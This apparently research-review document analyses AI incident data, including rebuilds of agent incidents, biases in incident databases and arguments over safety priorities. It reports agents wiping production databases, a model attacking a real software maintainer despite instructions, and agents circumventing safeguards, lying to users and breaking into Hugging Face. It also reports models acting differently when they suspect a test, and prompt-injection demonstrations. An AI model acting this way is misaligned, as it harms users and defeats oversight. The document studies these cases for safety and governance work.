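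The pooled figure doesn't show how much the risk from the shared database varied between models in this rebuild. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.6-sol wiped data in none of three sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the losses must therefore have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The rebuild also differs from SaaStr's account, in which the agent "panicked" at empty query results and ran destructive commands. In the rebuild, the agent loses the data more innocently, by running a routine test. This is plausible, because The Register reported that Lemkin found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a test without deleting a database. But the experiment is stronger evidence that a shared database can lead to this loss than it is for any account of what the agent did that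 day.

Replit's documentation now says that agent sessions use the development database, which is much the same change as in the control. Replit announced other fixes at the same time, including easier restoration and a planning mode that doesn't touch the code, so a later fall in deletions would not show which fix had worked.

### Results from 108 rebuilds

Wang and colleagues used language models for most of the work. They collected 253 reported incidents, and 244 passed the source check, 76 of them after corrections. Of the incidents that passed, 199 were eligible for rebuilding. To be eligible, an incident had to be reproducible without training a model, the harm had to result from an agent's own choice, and the agent's owner could not be malicious.

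The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, against at most 1% of control sessions. With GPT-5.6-luna, 64 of 357 incident sessions ended in harm, compared with 1 of 549 control sessions.

A control rate near zero mostly confirms that the builders removed the hazard. A valid control must make the harm impossible even for a reckless agent, and scripted reckless runs check this before the real models start. For example, if the tests use a temporary database, running them cannot delete production records. The 18% to 33% rate is more informative because it measures how often an agent doing an ordinary task ran into the hazard when it was there.

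Wang and colleagues then classified each replication with a statistical test that compares the two harm rates:

| Result in the main runs | Replications | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 32 | The harm rate was significantly higher with the hazard |
| Suggestive | 23 | Some incident sessions caused harm, but too few for a significant difference |
| Not reproduced | 51 | No incident session caused harm |
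| No control | 2 | Harm occurred, but no control session finished |

Chance can easily produce a suggestive result. With 15 sessions in each condition, harm in three incident sessions and no control sessions gives a p-value of 0.11. The clearer results seem stable, however. When the researchers repeated 15 well-known replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, every replication that had caused harm did so again, and the rest still caused none.

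The study reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but current models did so in only 57 (53%) in the main runs. The researchers then retried the 51 failures. Older or weaker models produced the harm in 23 of them without any change to the replication, and another 16 produced it after repairs, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. The repairs had to stay within what the report described, and the researchers made them to the controls too. But a single harmful session counts as a reproduction, and only the failures got further attempts. The 89% therefore shows that nearly all the reported harms can occur in some rebuild, but it doesn't establish that the reports named the right causes.

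### Why the agents took the harmful step

Further experiments changed one element but left the hazard in place, so harm was still possible. Each model was tested on the 7 to 11 replications where it had caused harm most consistently.

| Change to the incident condition | Share of sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length after each tool output | 83–98% |
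| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| The user's rule repeated in the request | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task available | 67–100% |
| The safe way named in the request | 17–60% |

These results suggest that the agents often failed to connect a fact with what it meant for their next action. In the Replit rebuild, a note that the tests would drop the production database was effective, while repeating the rule did much less.

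The researchers also returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and let the same model choose again, changing one thing each time. In 63 sessions, removing the request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. That resembles a specification failure in the instructions, or careless use if the person should have known better. In 53, a warning halved the harm whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had not noticed the hazard. In 42, the agent nearly always acted despite a warning in its context, and no change helped much. That makes the model itself the suspected cause, but the experiment doesn't distinguish a bad training signal from good training that did not carry over. The groups can overlap, and 62 sessions had more than one cause.

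Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, while average differences between models accounted for only 2%. The choice of model still mattered in 39 of the 108 replications, where some models caused harm and others did not.

### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

Before rebuilding any incidents, Wang and colleagues compared those that had caused real-world harm with attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 eligible harmful incidents, whereas 88 of the 89 demonstrations had one. The most common real-world harm was lost data, often because an agent acted on the wrong database, folder or account. Most demonstrations used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, but only two of the 72 harmful incidents did.

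Kumar and colleagues' registry supports part of this contrast, because almost none of its disclosures and demonstrations involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues also examined InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 agent safety tests, and found that every test contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong database when no attacker is involved.

The registry has 92 records of attacks in the wild that caused real harm and 87 of failures that caused real harm without an attacker, so it does not support the idea that most harm happens without an attacker. Wang and colleagues' collection differs partly because it excludes cases with malicious owners, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. It also counts ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately. If all ten had caused harm, including them would lower the share without an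 attacker from 86% to 76%. The 86% figure covers accidents and attacks involving agents whose owners meant no harm, so it does not measure how common malicious use is.

The rebuilt incidents also gave mixed results. All five models caused more harm without an attacker than in replications built around untrusted instructions, the group that includes prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker and in none of the 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. But across all kinds of attack, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one.

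### Training and intent

A supported replication shows that something in the agent's surroundings affects its behavior. For Replit, that strengthens the case for a deployment failure, since separate databases would have prevented the loss. But ROGUE-AI changes the situation and not the model, so it can't show which part of training made the model susceptible. That would require changing the training while keeping the situation fixed. A rebuild can't reveal a user's intent either, because the experimenters write the user's request.

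Having the original model and transcript helps, but it isn't enough to establish what in training caused an incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was real, then let the model continue with simulated tools.

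When asked directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. When an explicit instruction not to attack was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would make the incident a generalization failure. They also suspect that training favoured finishing the task, which could make the incident a specification failure. They had the model's full written reasoning, but say they would need details of its training to be confident in either explanation.

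### Weak points in the rebuilds

A model may behave differently if it suspects that its surroundings are artificial. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. A model that believes nobody is real may instead take risks it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their rerun because it recognised the simulation too often.

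More realistic material may help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that handcrafted tests made GPT-5.2 far more suspicious than simulations of ordinary use did. ROGUE-AI's scenarios count as handcrafted, although language models created them. In their favour, ten of the replications gave nearly the same results in two commercial coding products as in the researchers' own software.

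Incident reports seldom name the model involved, so the models tested usually differ from the original ones. A supported result shows that the incident could happen with a current model. If only an old model reproduces the incident, newer models may have stopped making that mistake. Neither result shows what went wrong inside the original agent.

Even a saved copy of the original situation may not be faithful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored each one five times. The restored copies always matched one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed that they differed from the original run in 9 or 20 of the 24 cases, depending on how often tools failed at random. The saved states had omitted the position in a sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed the differences, which had never changed the final score.

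A bigger concern is that language models built the experiments. To check this, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 sessions for one set and 11 of 33 for the other, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases. The overall rate may therefore be more reliable than the result for any one incident. Seven reproduced replications, five of them supported, also had no control that differed only in the hazard. In two other supported replications, a malicious component did the harm regardless of what the agent sent. Excluding the supported replications with either problem could reduce their number from 32 to 25.

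The root-cause labels also came from language models, and they often changed on relabelling. They affected which incidents the researchers chose to rebuild and how they grouped the results. A program decides whether a session caused harm, so the labels don't affect that judgment.

In twelve replications, no model reproduced the harm. Seven of these replications concern deleted data or cloud systems, including a version of the AWS outage. The reports on those incidents give the destructive command but little of the conversation and tool output that came before it, so the builders had to guess what had led the agent to run it.

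## What the counts leave out

Researchers can only code or reconstruct incidents that reached a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, public databases capture only a fraction of the harm AI systems do. The missing harm may have different causes from the recorded harm. If a database received every deepfake fraud but only one in ten faulty benefit decisions, fraud could look like the bigger problem even if the coders made no mistakes.

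### What each step loses

The effects of the six filters between an event and a database entry compound. Suppose specification failures are as common as malicious use, and each filter lets through 70% of the malicious use and 50% of the specification failures. After six filters, about 12% of the malicious use and under 2% of the specification failures remain. Malicious use then makes up 88% of the records.

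Malicious use is probably easier to detect than specification failures. People tend to notice when their savings disappear or a fake video of them circulates, whereas a system with a bad objective can seem to be working well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model for choosing which high-risk patients should get extra care. It used the past cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this, and no single patient could have seen the pattern. Generalization failures vary more in how noticeable they are. People will usually notice a car that brakes for no reason, but they may miss slightly worse answers about unfamiliar cases.

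Incident counts miss malicious use when victims don't recognize that AI was involved. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice, for example, may report an ordinary fraud.

Disclosure depends on who has the facts. A victim can go to the police or a newspaper, but a developer that finds a faulty reward seldom has to tell anyone. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but neither law requires anyone to publish those reports. Companies also have less to lose by describing an attacker than by admitting that their training went wrong. Disclosure therefore skews the counts towards malicious use, although governments sometimes keep terrorism cases quiet.

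Journalists prefer sudden and novel events, so Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the US, but to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The chatbot's reply could be a specification or a generalization failure, while the credit model is more likely to be a specification failure because it probably does what its developer asked. Once a harm is as common as sexual deepfakes, few individual cases make the news, so surveys measure it better than incident reports do.

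Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read, so submissions largely reflect what the press chooses to cover. Most of the top contributors come from civil society (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). People who know how a model was trained are probably under-represented, which again makes specification failures harder to find.

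Editors then decide how much harm goes into one entry. If a translation system makes the same offensive mistake for a thousand users, it may get a single entry, while frauds by different people can each get their own. This raises malicious use's share of the entries. But Paeth and colleagues explain that editors often put a long disinformation campaign into one entry because journalists write about it as one story. Richards and colleagues see a bias towards technical faults, which they think the AI Incident Database encourages because it was modelled on aviation safety.

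Finally, a count can leave out incidents that fall outside its scope. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language models with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, matched none of the ranked risks. They included discriminatory hiring tools and false facial recognition matches, which are real harms but not security weaknesses in a language model.

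### Harm without a single event

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tries them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. They worked less well for what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, mild harms that continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end.

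A single image from the wave of Grok deepfakes might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but millions of them together would rate 4 or 5. Regulators had treated psychological harm from chatbots as severe, but it never scored above 3 in any one category. It scored 3 in several, and the scale had no way to combine those scores.

Companies sometimes measure such harms in their own logs. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could seriously distort a user's beliefs or decisions. Gomez and colleagues report that the company found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but that the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Few of those conversations would be recorded in an incident database.

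Leaving out slow harms probably lowers the recorded share of specification failures. A chatbot rewarded in training for pleasing people may flatter them a little in every conversation, whereas a fraudster acts at a particular moment against a particular victim. But some slow harms have other causes. When employees gradually stop checking an AI system's work, the cause is their carelessness or their employer's poor oversight.

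Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banking, where firms expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI publishes figures on signs of mental health crises and Anthropic publishes figures on "disempowerment potential", so the two sets can't be combined.

### What only the provider sees

AI providers screen prompts and responses, pass suspicious conversations to slower, more thorough classifiers, and periodically review their logs. Sidhu and colleagues describe these systems as looking for harmful content or policy breaches, so the systems are better suited to finding misuse than to finding a bad objective. They also miss many incidents. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

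Threat reports about banned accounts, which several providers publish, give a second view of malicious use. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, influence operators and hackers. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, describes how government-backed hackers used Google's Gemini models for tasks such as research, translation and coding. Google concluded that Gemini had made them more productive but had not given them new capabilities.

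Much of this activity would never have reached a newspaper, because the attempt failed or the target did not know that the attacker had used AI. The reports therefore suggest that incident databases undercount malicious use, especially hacking. But researchers can't simply add the two sets of figures, because a banned network may have harmed thousands of people or nobody, and providers choose which cases to publish. Each provider also sees only its own service. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no logs with its developer, and the nudification tools that Li and colleagues could identify used such models.

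Providers also often don't know what happens after someone misuses their model. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn whether anybody was hurt. News reports usually describe the victim but include little about how the attacker used the model.

### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete record of harm would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

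recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In this invented example, recorded incidents rise from 10 to 40 in a year, for three different reasons:

| | Uses | Harms per 100,000 uses | Harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year, if use grew | 40 million | 1 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, if attention grew | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
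| Second year, if risk grew | 10 million | 4 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

A rise from 10 to 40 incidents in a database could have three explanations. Incidents may have received more attention, in which case no more people were harmed than before. More people may have used the system, in which case four times as many were harmed but the system was no worse. Or the system, or the way people used it, may have become more harmful. The database would show 40 incidents in each case.

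Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from risk in conversations where Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's published figures on how often such conversations occur and how its models respond. They estimated that there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations thus increased about 1.7-fold, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

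Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve over the same period. Only six of the twelve concerned individual people, and the rest covered safety tests or general warnings. Someone relying on the database could easily have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous per conversation, when they were probably becoming safer.

Chatbot use has probably risen while harm per conversation has fallen, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Using rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues put the chance of this at 59%, and the chance that harm per conversation had risen at 10%. The remaining 32% covers outcomes too close to call. These estimates apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which may respond quite differently.

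Malicious use has grown more than any other cause as a share of recorded incidents, but its rate is the hardest to estimate because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For voice-clone fraud, they had to use a broad population as the denominator instead of the people fraudsters had targeted.

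Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify the reports. NASA states that the reports cannot be used to estimate the total number of times a problem occurs or to establish a stable trend. Kumar and colleagues apply this long-established aviation rule to their registry of agent incidents.

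*An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Research Council, 2009) explains that researchers need probability sampling to draw valid conclusions about a whole population from part of it. In probability sampling, cases are chosen at random with known chances of selection. Volunteered reports don't meet this standard because the people who submit them select themselves. Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents has the same problem, since it was drawn from the database and not from all AI harm in the world.

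Voluntary reports can still support estimates of frequency if nearly every event gets reported and someone can check this. No AI database has coverage that complete. For comparison, Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator. At least ten other systems supplement the main reporting system.

### Severity by cause

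A plain count also gives a rude chatbot reply the same weight as a fatal crash. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rates the incidents in its tracker from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of several types of harm. Its interactive charts can separate severe incidents by intent, but its written findings give only the direction of the trend, without figures. An earlier version reports that, over the previous five years, malicious actors had accounted for a growing share of incidents with moderate or severe harm of more than one type. Their share of all incidents was growing too, so this doesn't show that malicious use does more harm per incident than other causes.

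*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in products built on language models, separates frequency from severity more clearly. It attributes 76% of its incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. Yet it warns that the rarer attacks can do disproportionately severe harm. Severity here mainly means damage to the organisation running the product, which is different from the harm to a person shown in a deepfake.

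The ratings are very unevenly distributed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had a rating of 1 and only ten had a rating of 5. The ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so a 4 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 2. Mylius, who designed the ratings, also doesn't treat a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm. An average across incidents or types of harm therefore has no clear meaning.

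Giudici and colleagues avoid averages by measuring how unevenly incidents spread across the five levels. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, mostly because the recorded incidents rarely did any environmental damage. A type of harm would score 0.462 if every incident had the lowest rating. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring types may deserve closer attention, but they caution that a higher score does not by itself mean more severe harm.

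Measuring harm in money would solve the problem of scale but not that of rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 999 cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million. The average is about $110,000, which is far from the cost of any of them, and the large incident accounts for 91% of the loss. A random sample of 200 incidents has an 80% chance of missing it, and the sample average would then be $10,000. If the large incident were the only generalization failure, that cause would account for 0.1% of incidents and 91% of the harm.

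Losses from incidents can be very uneven. Wei and Heim mention a single AI-assisted fraud that cost $25.6 million, as much as 2,560 thefts of $10,000. Some incidents that coders can't rate may also be severe. When coders rated an early set from the AI Incident Database by hand, they classed six incidents as severe and 16 as unclear in severity.

### Small incidents and rare disasters

If small incidents reliably predicted large ones, their number would matter even though each does little harm. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave the best-known version of this idea in 1931. He wrote that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew the figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that preventing accidents at the bottom would prevent a proportionate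 number of major injuries.

The ratio alone doesn't justify that conclusion, but later versions often include it. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), for instance, calls the ratio a law under which one of the 29 minor incidents "inevitably" leads to a serious one. Heinrich also sorted accidents by cause and blamed 88% of them on unsafe acts by people. Critics have objected that this figure relied on reports from supervisors, who had reason to blame workers rather than their own management.

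Later studies of the triangle have had mixed results. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found in 1998 that Finnish construction had fewer deaths in years with more reported accidents. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths. One possible reason is that careful organisations report more of their small problems. But Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found in 2018, in a study of more than 25,000 US mining sites, that less serious injuries did help predict fatal ones.

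These results are compatible if small accidents predict large ones only when both arise in the same way. The standard cautionary example is the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. It happened after workers overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant and flammable liquid escaped through a vent. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of good process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Injury rates mostly reflect events such as falls and cuts, and a refinery can reduce those without making an explosion any less likely.

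Some small incidents at Texas City did matter. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had been involved in eight serious incidents over the previous decade, and the refinery had not investigated most of them. Anyone tracking those incidents would have learned far more about the danger than they could from the injury rate.

Kroll and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI. They say that a model's good scores on safety or fairness tests describe one component, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Their examples include Boeing, which cited a flight-control subsystem's good record in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX. The two versions differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it takes a chatbot's record in ordinary conversations as evidence about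 an agent with access to live systems.

Weighing small incidents by how close each came to disaster is better than counting them. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes how nuclear engineers use detailed models of each plant to calculate the chance that a given fault would have led to reactor core damage. The paper also mentions an aircraft that crashed in October 2018. The aircraft's flight the day before was a far more useful warning than many minor delays, because it had a similar malfunction that an extra pilot in the cockpit helped to correct.

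Nobody has a comparable model for an AI agent, so the weights would be rough judgments. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, which means many of the most informative events go unrecorded. AI also changes faster than a refinery. A new AI model may fail in ways the old one never did, and attackers change their methods when a defence works.

Small AI incidents may, however, be more informative than small industrial ones in one respect. Thousands of organisations can use copies of the same model, so a mistake that deletes a test file at one company could delete a hospital's records at another. It is therefore useful to ask whether the behaviour in a small incident could do much greater harm with more access. By that test, the number of invented court citations is little help in predicting whether agents will break out of a test environment,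 but the early signs that an internal team at OpenAI saw in late May, several weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, were very informative.

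## What the distribution implies for where effort should go

Judging a small incident by the harm it could have done helps investigators decide which incidents to study. Governments and AI companies face a broader choice between kinds of work, such as educating users, changing how companies train models or restricting what agents can access. Several of the teams that collected incidents have reached different conclusions about that choice.

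### The case for measures outside the model

Li and colleagues, who found malicious use in 40% of their generative AI incidents, want non-technical measures such as public education, disclosure and regulation to take priority, mainly because of who gets hurt. People who use generative AI get most of its benefits, while most of the reported harm falls on others, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Users therefore risk little, and victims can put pressure on developers only indirectly, such as through lawsuits. Li and colleagues conclude that an outside body will probably have to require or reward better protection. Their argument would still hold if malicious use caused half as many incidents, provided that most victims had never used the system.

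Li and colleagues' clearest example is sexual deepfakes. They would rather stop people from making the images, because the US Take It Down Act leaves it to victims to get them removed, and they suggest considering limits on access to open-source models. They also recommend tracking where content came from and detecting synthetic media, though they acknowledge the objection that a fake nude image can hurt its subject even if everyone can tell it is fake.

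Jiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about children. They think testing the model is necessary but can't anticipate most of the harm in their incidents. In the Character.AI case, for example, every reply could have passed a safety check, yet months of conversation still made a teenager dependent on the chatbot. They would turn off features such as intimate role play and voice cloning for minors by default, require systems to verify consent before altering pictures of real people, and require a child-specific assessment before a school deploys a high-stakes system.

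Jiao and colleagues count 447 incidents in which sexualisation or sexual exploitation was the main harm to the child, and malicious use was the primary failure in only 100 of them. They infer that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these cases. But another 138 are violations of contextual norms, a label that also covers some harmful uses. An image generator that refused to undress real children could prevent many incidents under either label.

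The same problem affects any argument that assumes the remedy belongs where the cause is. A burglar causes a burglary, but a better lock may be the best way to prevent it. If users cause most incidents, the easiest remedy could be a change to the model, and if a model's errors cause most of them, it could be a rule for the people who act on its output.

### A remedy for each mechanism

Hoffmann argues that each of the six mechanisms of harm needs its own approach. Security measures reduce misuse and attacks but do not prevent harm from a working system used in an unsuitable setting. Testing and performance standards reduce AI failures but do not make human reviewers more alert.

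People who look only for malfunctions can miss harms like those from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Chicago's police began using it in 2016. A later evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and that officers reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to arrest a suspect. Hoffmann treats this as harm from integrating a working system into a police force with limited time. Better security would not have freed up officers' time, but an assessment before the purchase might have revealed the problem.

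Matching remedies to mechanisms identifies who can act, but not how to divide a budget. Spending equally on all six mechanisms would be as much a judgement about priorities as spending everything on one.

Hoffmann also argues that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, so rules that apply only above some amount of computing power would miss a lot of harm. The evidence is a series of harmful single-purpose systems, including COMPAS, a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. US courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions, but it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

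Such cases show that simple systems can do serious harm. They don't establish a weak correlation. Hoffmann did not calculate one, and doing so would require figures on how widely people used each system. Simple systems have also been in use for longer. And past incidents are a poor guide to what more capable systems could do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which a shift-scheduling program could not have done.

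### The case for acting before the incidents

The worry about loss of control is that people could not stop an AI system, or could stop it only by accepting enormous losses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that incident databases are poorly suited to detecting early signs of this, because few such signs make the news. When a coding agent gets around a block on deleting files, a user may lose some work. The same behaviour in a military system or a power grid could be catastrophic, and models that can carry out longer tasks may also become better at concealing what they do.

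On this view, a low count is no reason to wait. If the first severe incident could be irreversible, the work has to be done before it happens, when the record will contain little evidence that the work is needed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident among their 698, but they did find agents that disregarded direct instructions, circumvented safeguards and lied to users, which they regard as precursors to something worse.

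The argument is weakest in the step from precursor to catastrophe. Agents that evade a guardrail on a laptop may do the same with more access, but some of the 698 incidents may be ordinary errors that better models will stop making. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that models may become less inclined to scheme as alignment methods improve. They also give no probability of catastrophe, and without one their argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Their own request, however, is modest and mainly for investment in monitoring.

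The two camps are closer than they may seem. Li and colleagues accept that some investment in assessing existential risks is essential for long-term planning, and they disagree with the other camp mostly about how much to invest.

### Where effort goes now

Counts of research papers give a rough idea of current effort. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study's main question was whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and none of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. It also gives the most recent breakdown of safety research by topic. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and there were 2,182 over the whole period:

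| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19% |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 398 | 18% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| All other topics | 573 | 26% |

Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems. People who study incidents could cite that figure as evidence of neglect, as could those who worry about loss of control with the 28 papers.

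Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies and six US universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, and found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. Just four papers in the whole collection dealt with content moderation and filtering.

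Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, a focus on existential risk, and companies keeping data on deployed systems to themselves. The last cause is the easiest to address, and they propose giving approved researchers access to companies' logs, with legal protection for both groups.

Paper counts are an imperfect measure of effort, because companies do not publish everything and one paper may take a student a few months while another requires an expensive training run. The counts also depend on how papers are classified. Silva puts most work on discrimination and privacy under ethics, which has 4,226 papers, almost twice as many as safety. The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, so they can't be compared with Silva's shares of safety papers, and their data end in March 2025.

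The topics also do not correspond to the three causes. Alignment training can address a bad reward or poor generalization, and red-teamers can look for weaknesses that attackers could exploit or for mistakes that honest users would encounter. Comparing these shares with the shares of incidents would therefore not show which cause researchers neglect.

Organisations' responses to AI incidents look quite different from what researchers publish. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) covers 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. A language model found some response to the incident in about 6,900 of them and assigned up to five labels to each. The labelling started from a list of measures, such as risk management, testing and disclosure, that the MIT AI Risk Initiative had compiled from 13 existing frameworks. Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) were for types of response missing from that list,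 including withdrawing a feature, suing, fining a company, compensating victims and retraining staff.

Published frameworks thus leave out much of what people do after something goes wrong. After a dispute over a refund, for example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot, which it could do without diagnosing the chatbot's error. But the total also includes denials of responsibility, which may protect the company but no one else. A widely covered incident can contribute many articles, so the number of labels can't be read as a count of incidents. Despite its title, the study records which responses journalists mentioned and does not measure which of them worked.

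### What a priority claim needs

To decide where one more unit of money or staff time would do the most good, we need two quantities for each cause:

harm prevented = expected harm × fraction of that harm that one more unit of effort would prevent

An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that a year's incidents have known causes, and that somebody has measured both the harm and the effect of extra work:

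| Cause | Incidents | Harm per incident | Expected harm | Fraction prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| Specification failure | 30 | 2 | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Generalization failure | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Generalization failure, with a rare disaster | 10 | 1 | 110 | 1% | 1.1 |

Users cause 60% of the incidents, but an extra unit of effort prevents twice as much harm when it goes to specification failures as when it goes to users. Specification failures cause half as many incidents as users do but the same total harm, and the extra effort prevents twice as large a fraction of that harm.

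The last row adds a 0.1% chance each year that a generalization failure causes a loss of 100,000. That adds 100 to the expected harm and makes work on generalization 11 times as valuable, although the list of incidents is the same. If the chance were 0.05%, work on generalization would have a value of 0.6, the same as work on users. At 0.11%, it would be as valuable as work on specification.

Incident records cannot distinguish between such small probabilities. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, work on generalization would be worth 10.1, but ten years would still pass without a disaster about 90% of the time. Ten years without a disaster are therefore consistent with a value of either 0.1 or 10.1.

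The example also assumes that the same work prevents 1% of the everyday failures and 1% of the disaster risk. Work that stops cars from braking for no reason may do very little about an AI system that escapes control. If it removed only 0.1% of the disaster risk, its total value would be 0.2. People who put loss of control first need to show both that the risk is large and that the work they propose would reduce it.

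If the rare disaster is left out, work on specification still appears better than work on users unless coders misfile at least half of the specification failures under generalization. An error in the fraction prevented can have the same effect, because lowering it from 2% to 1% also reduces the estimate for specification from 1.2 to 0.6. That fraction usually falls as people finish the easiest fixes, so a very harmful cause may still be a poor choice for additional effort if many people already work on it.

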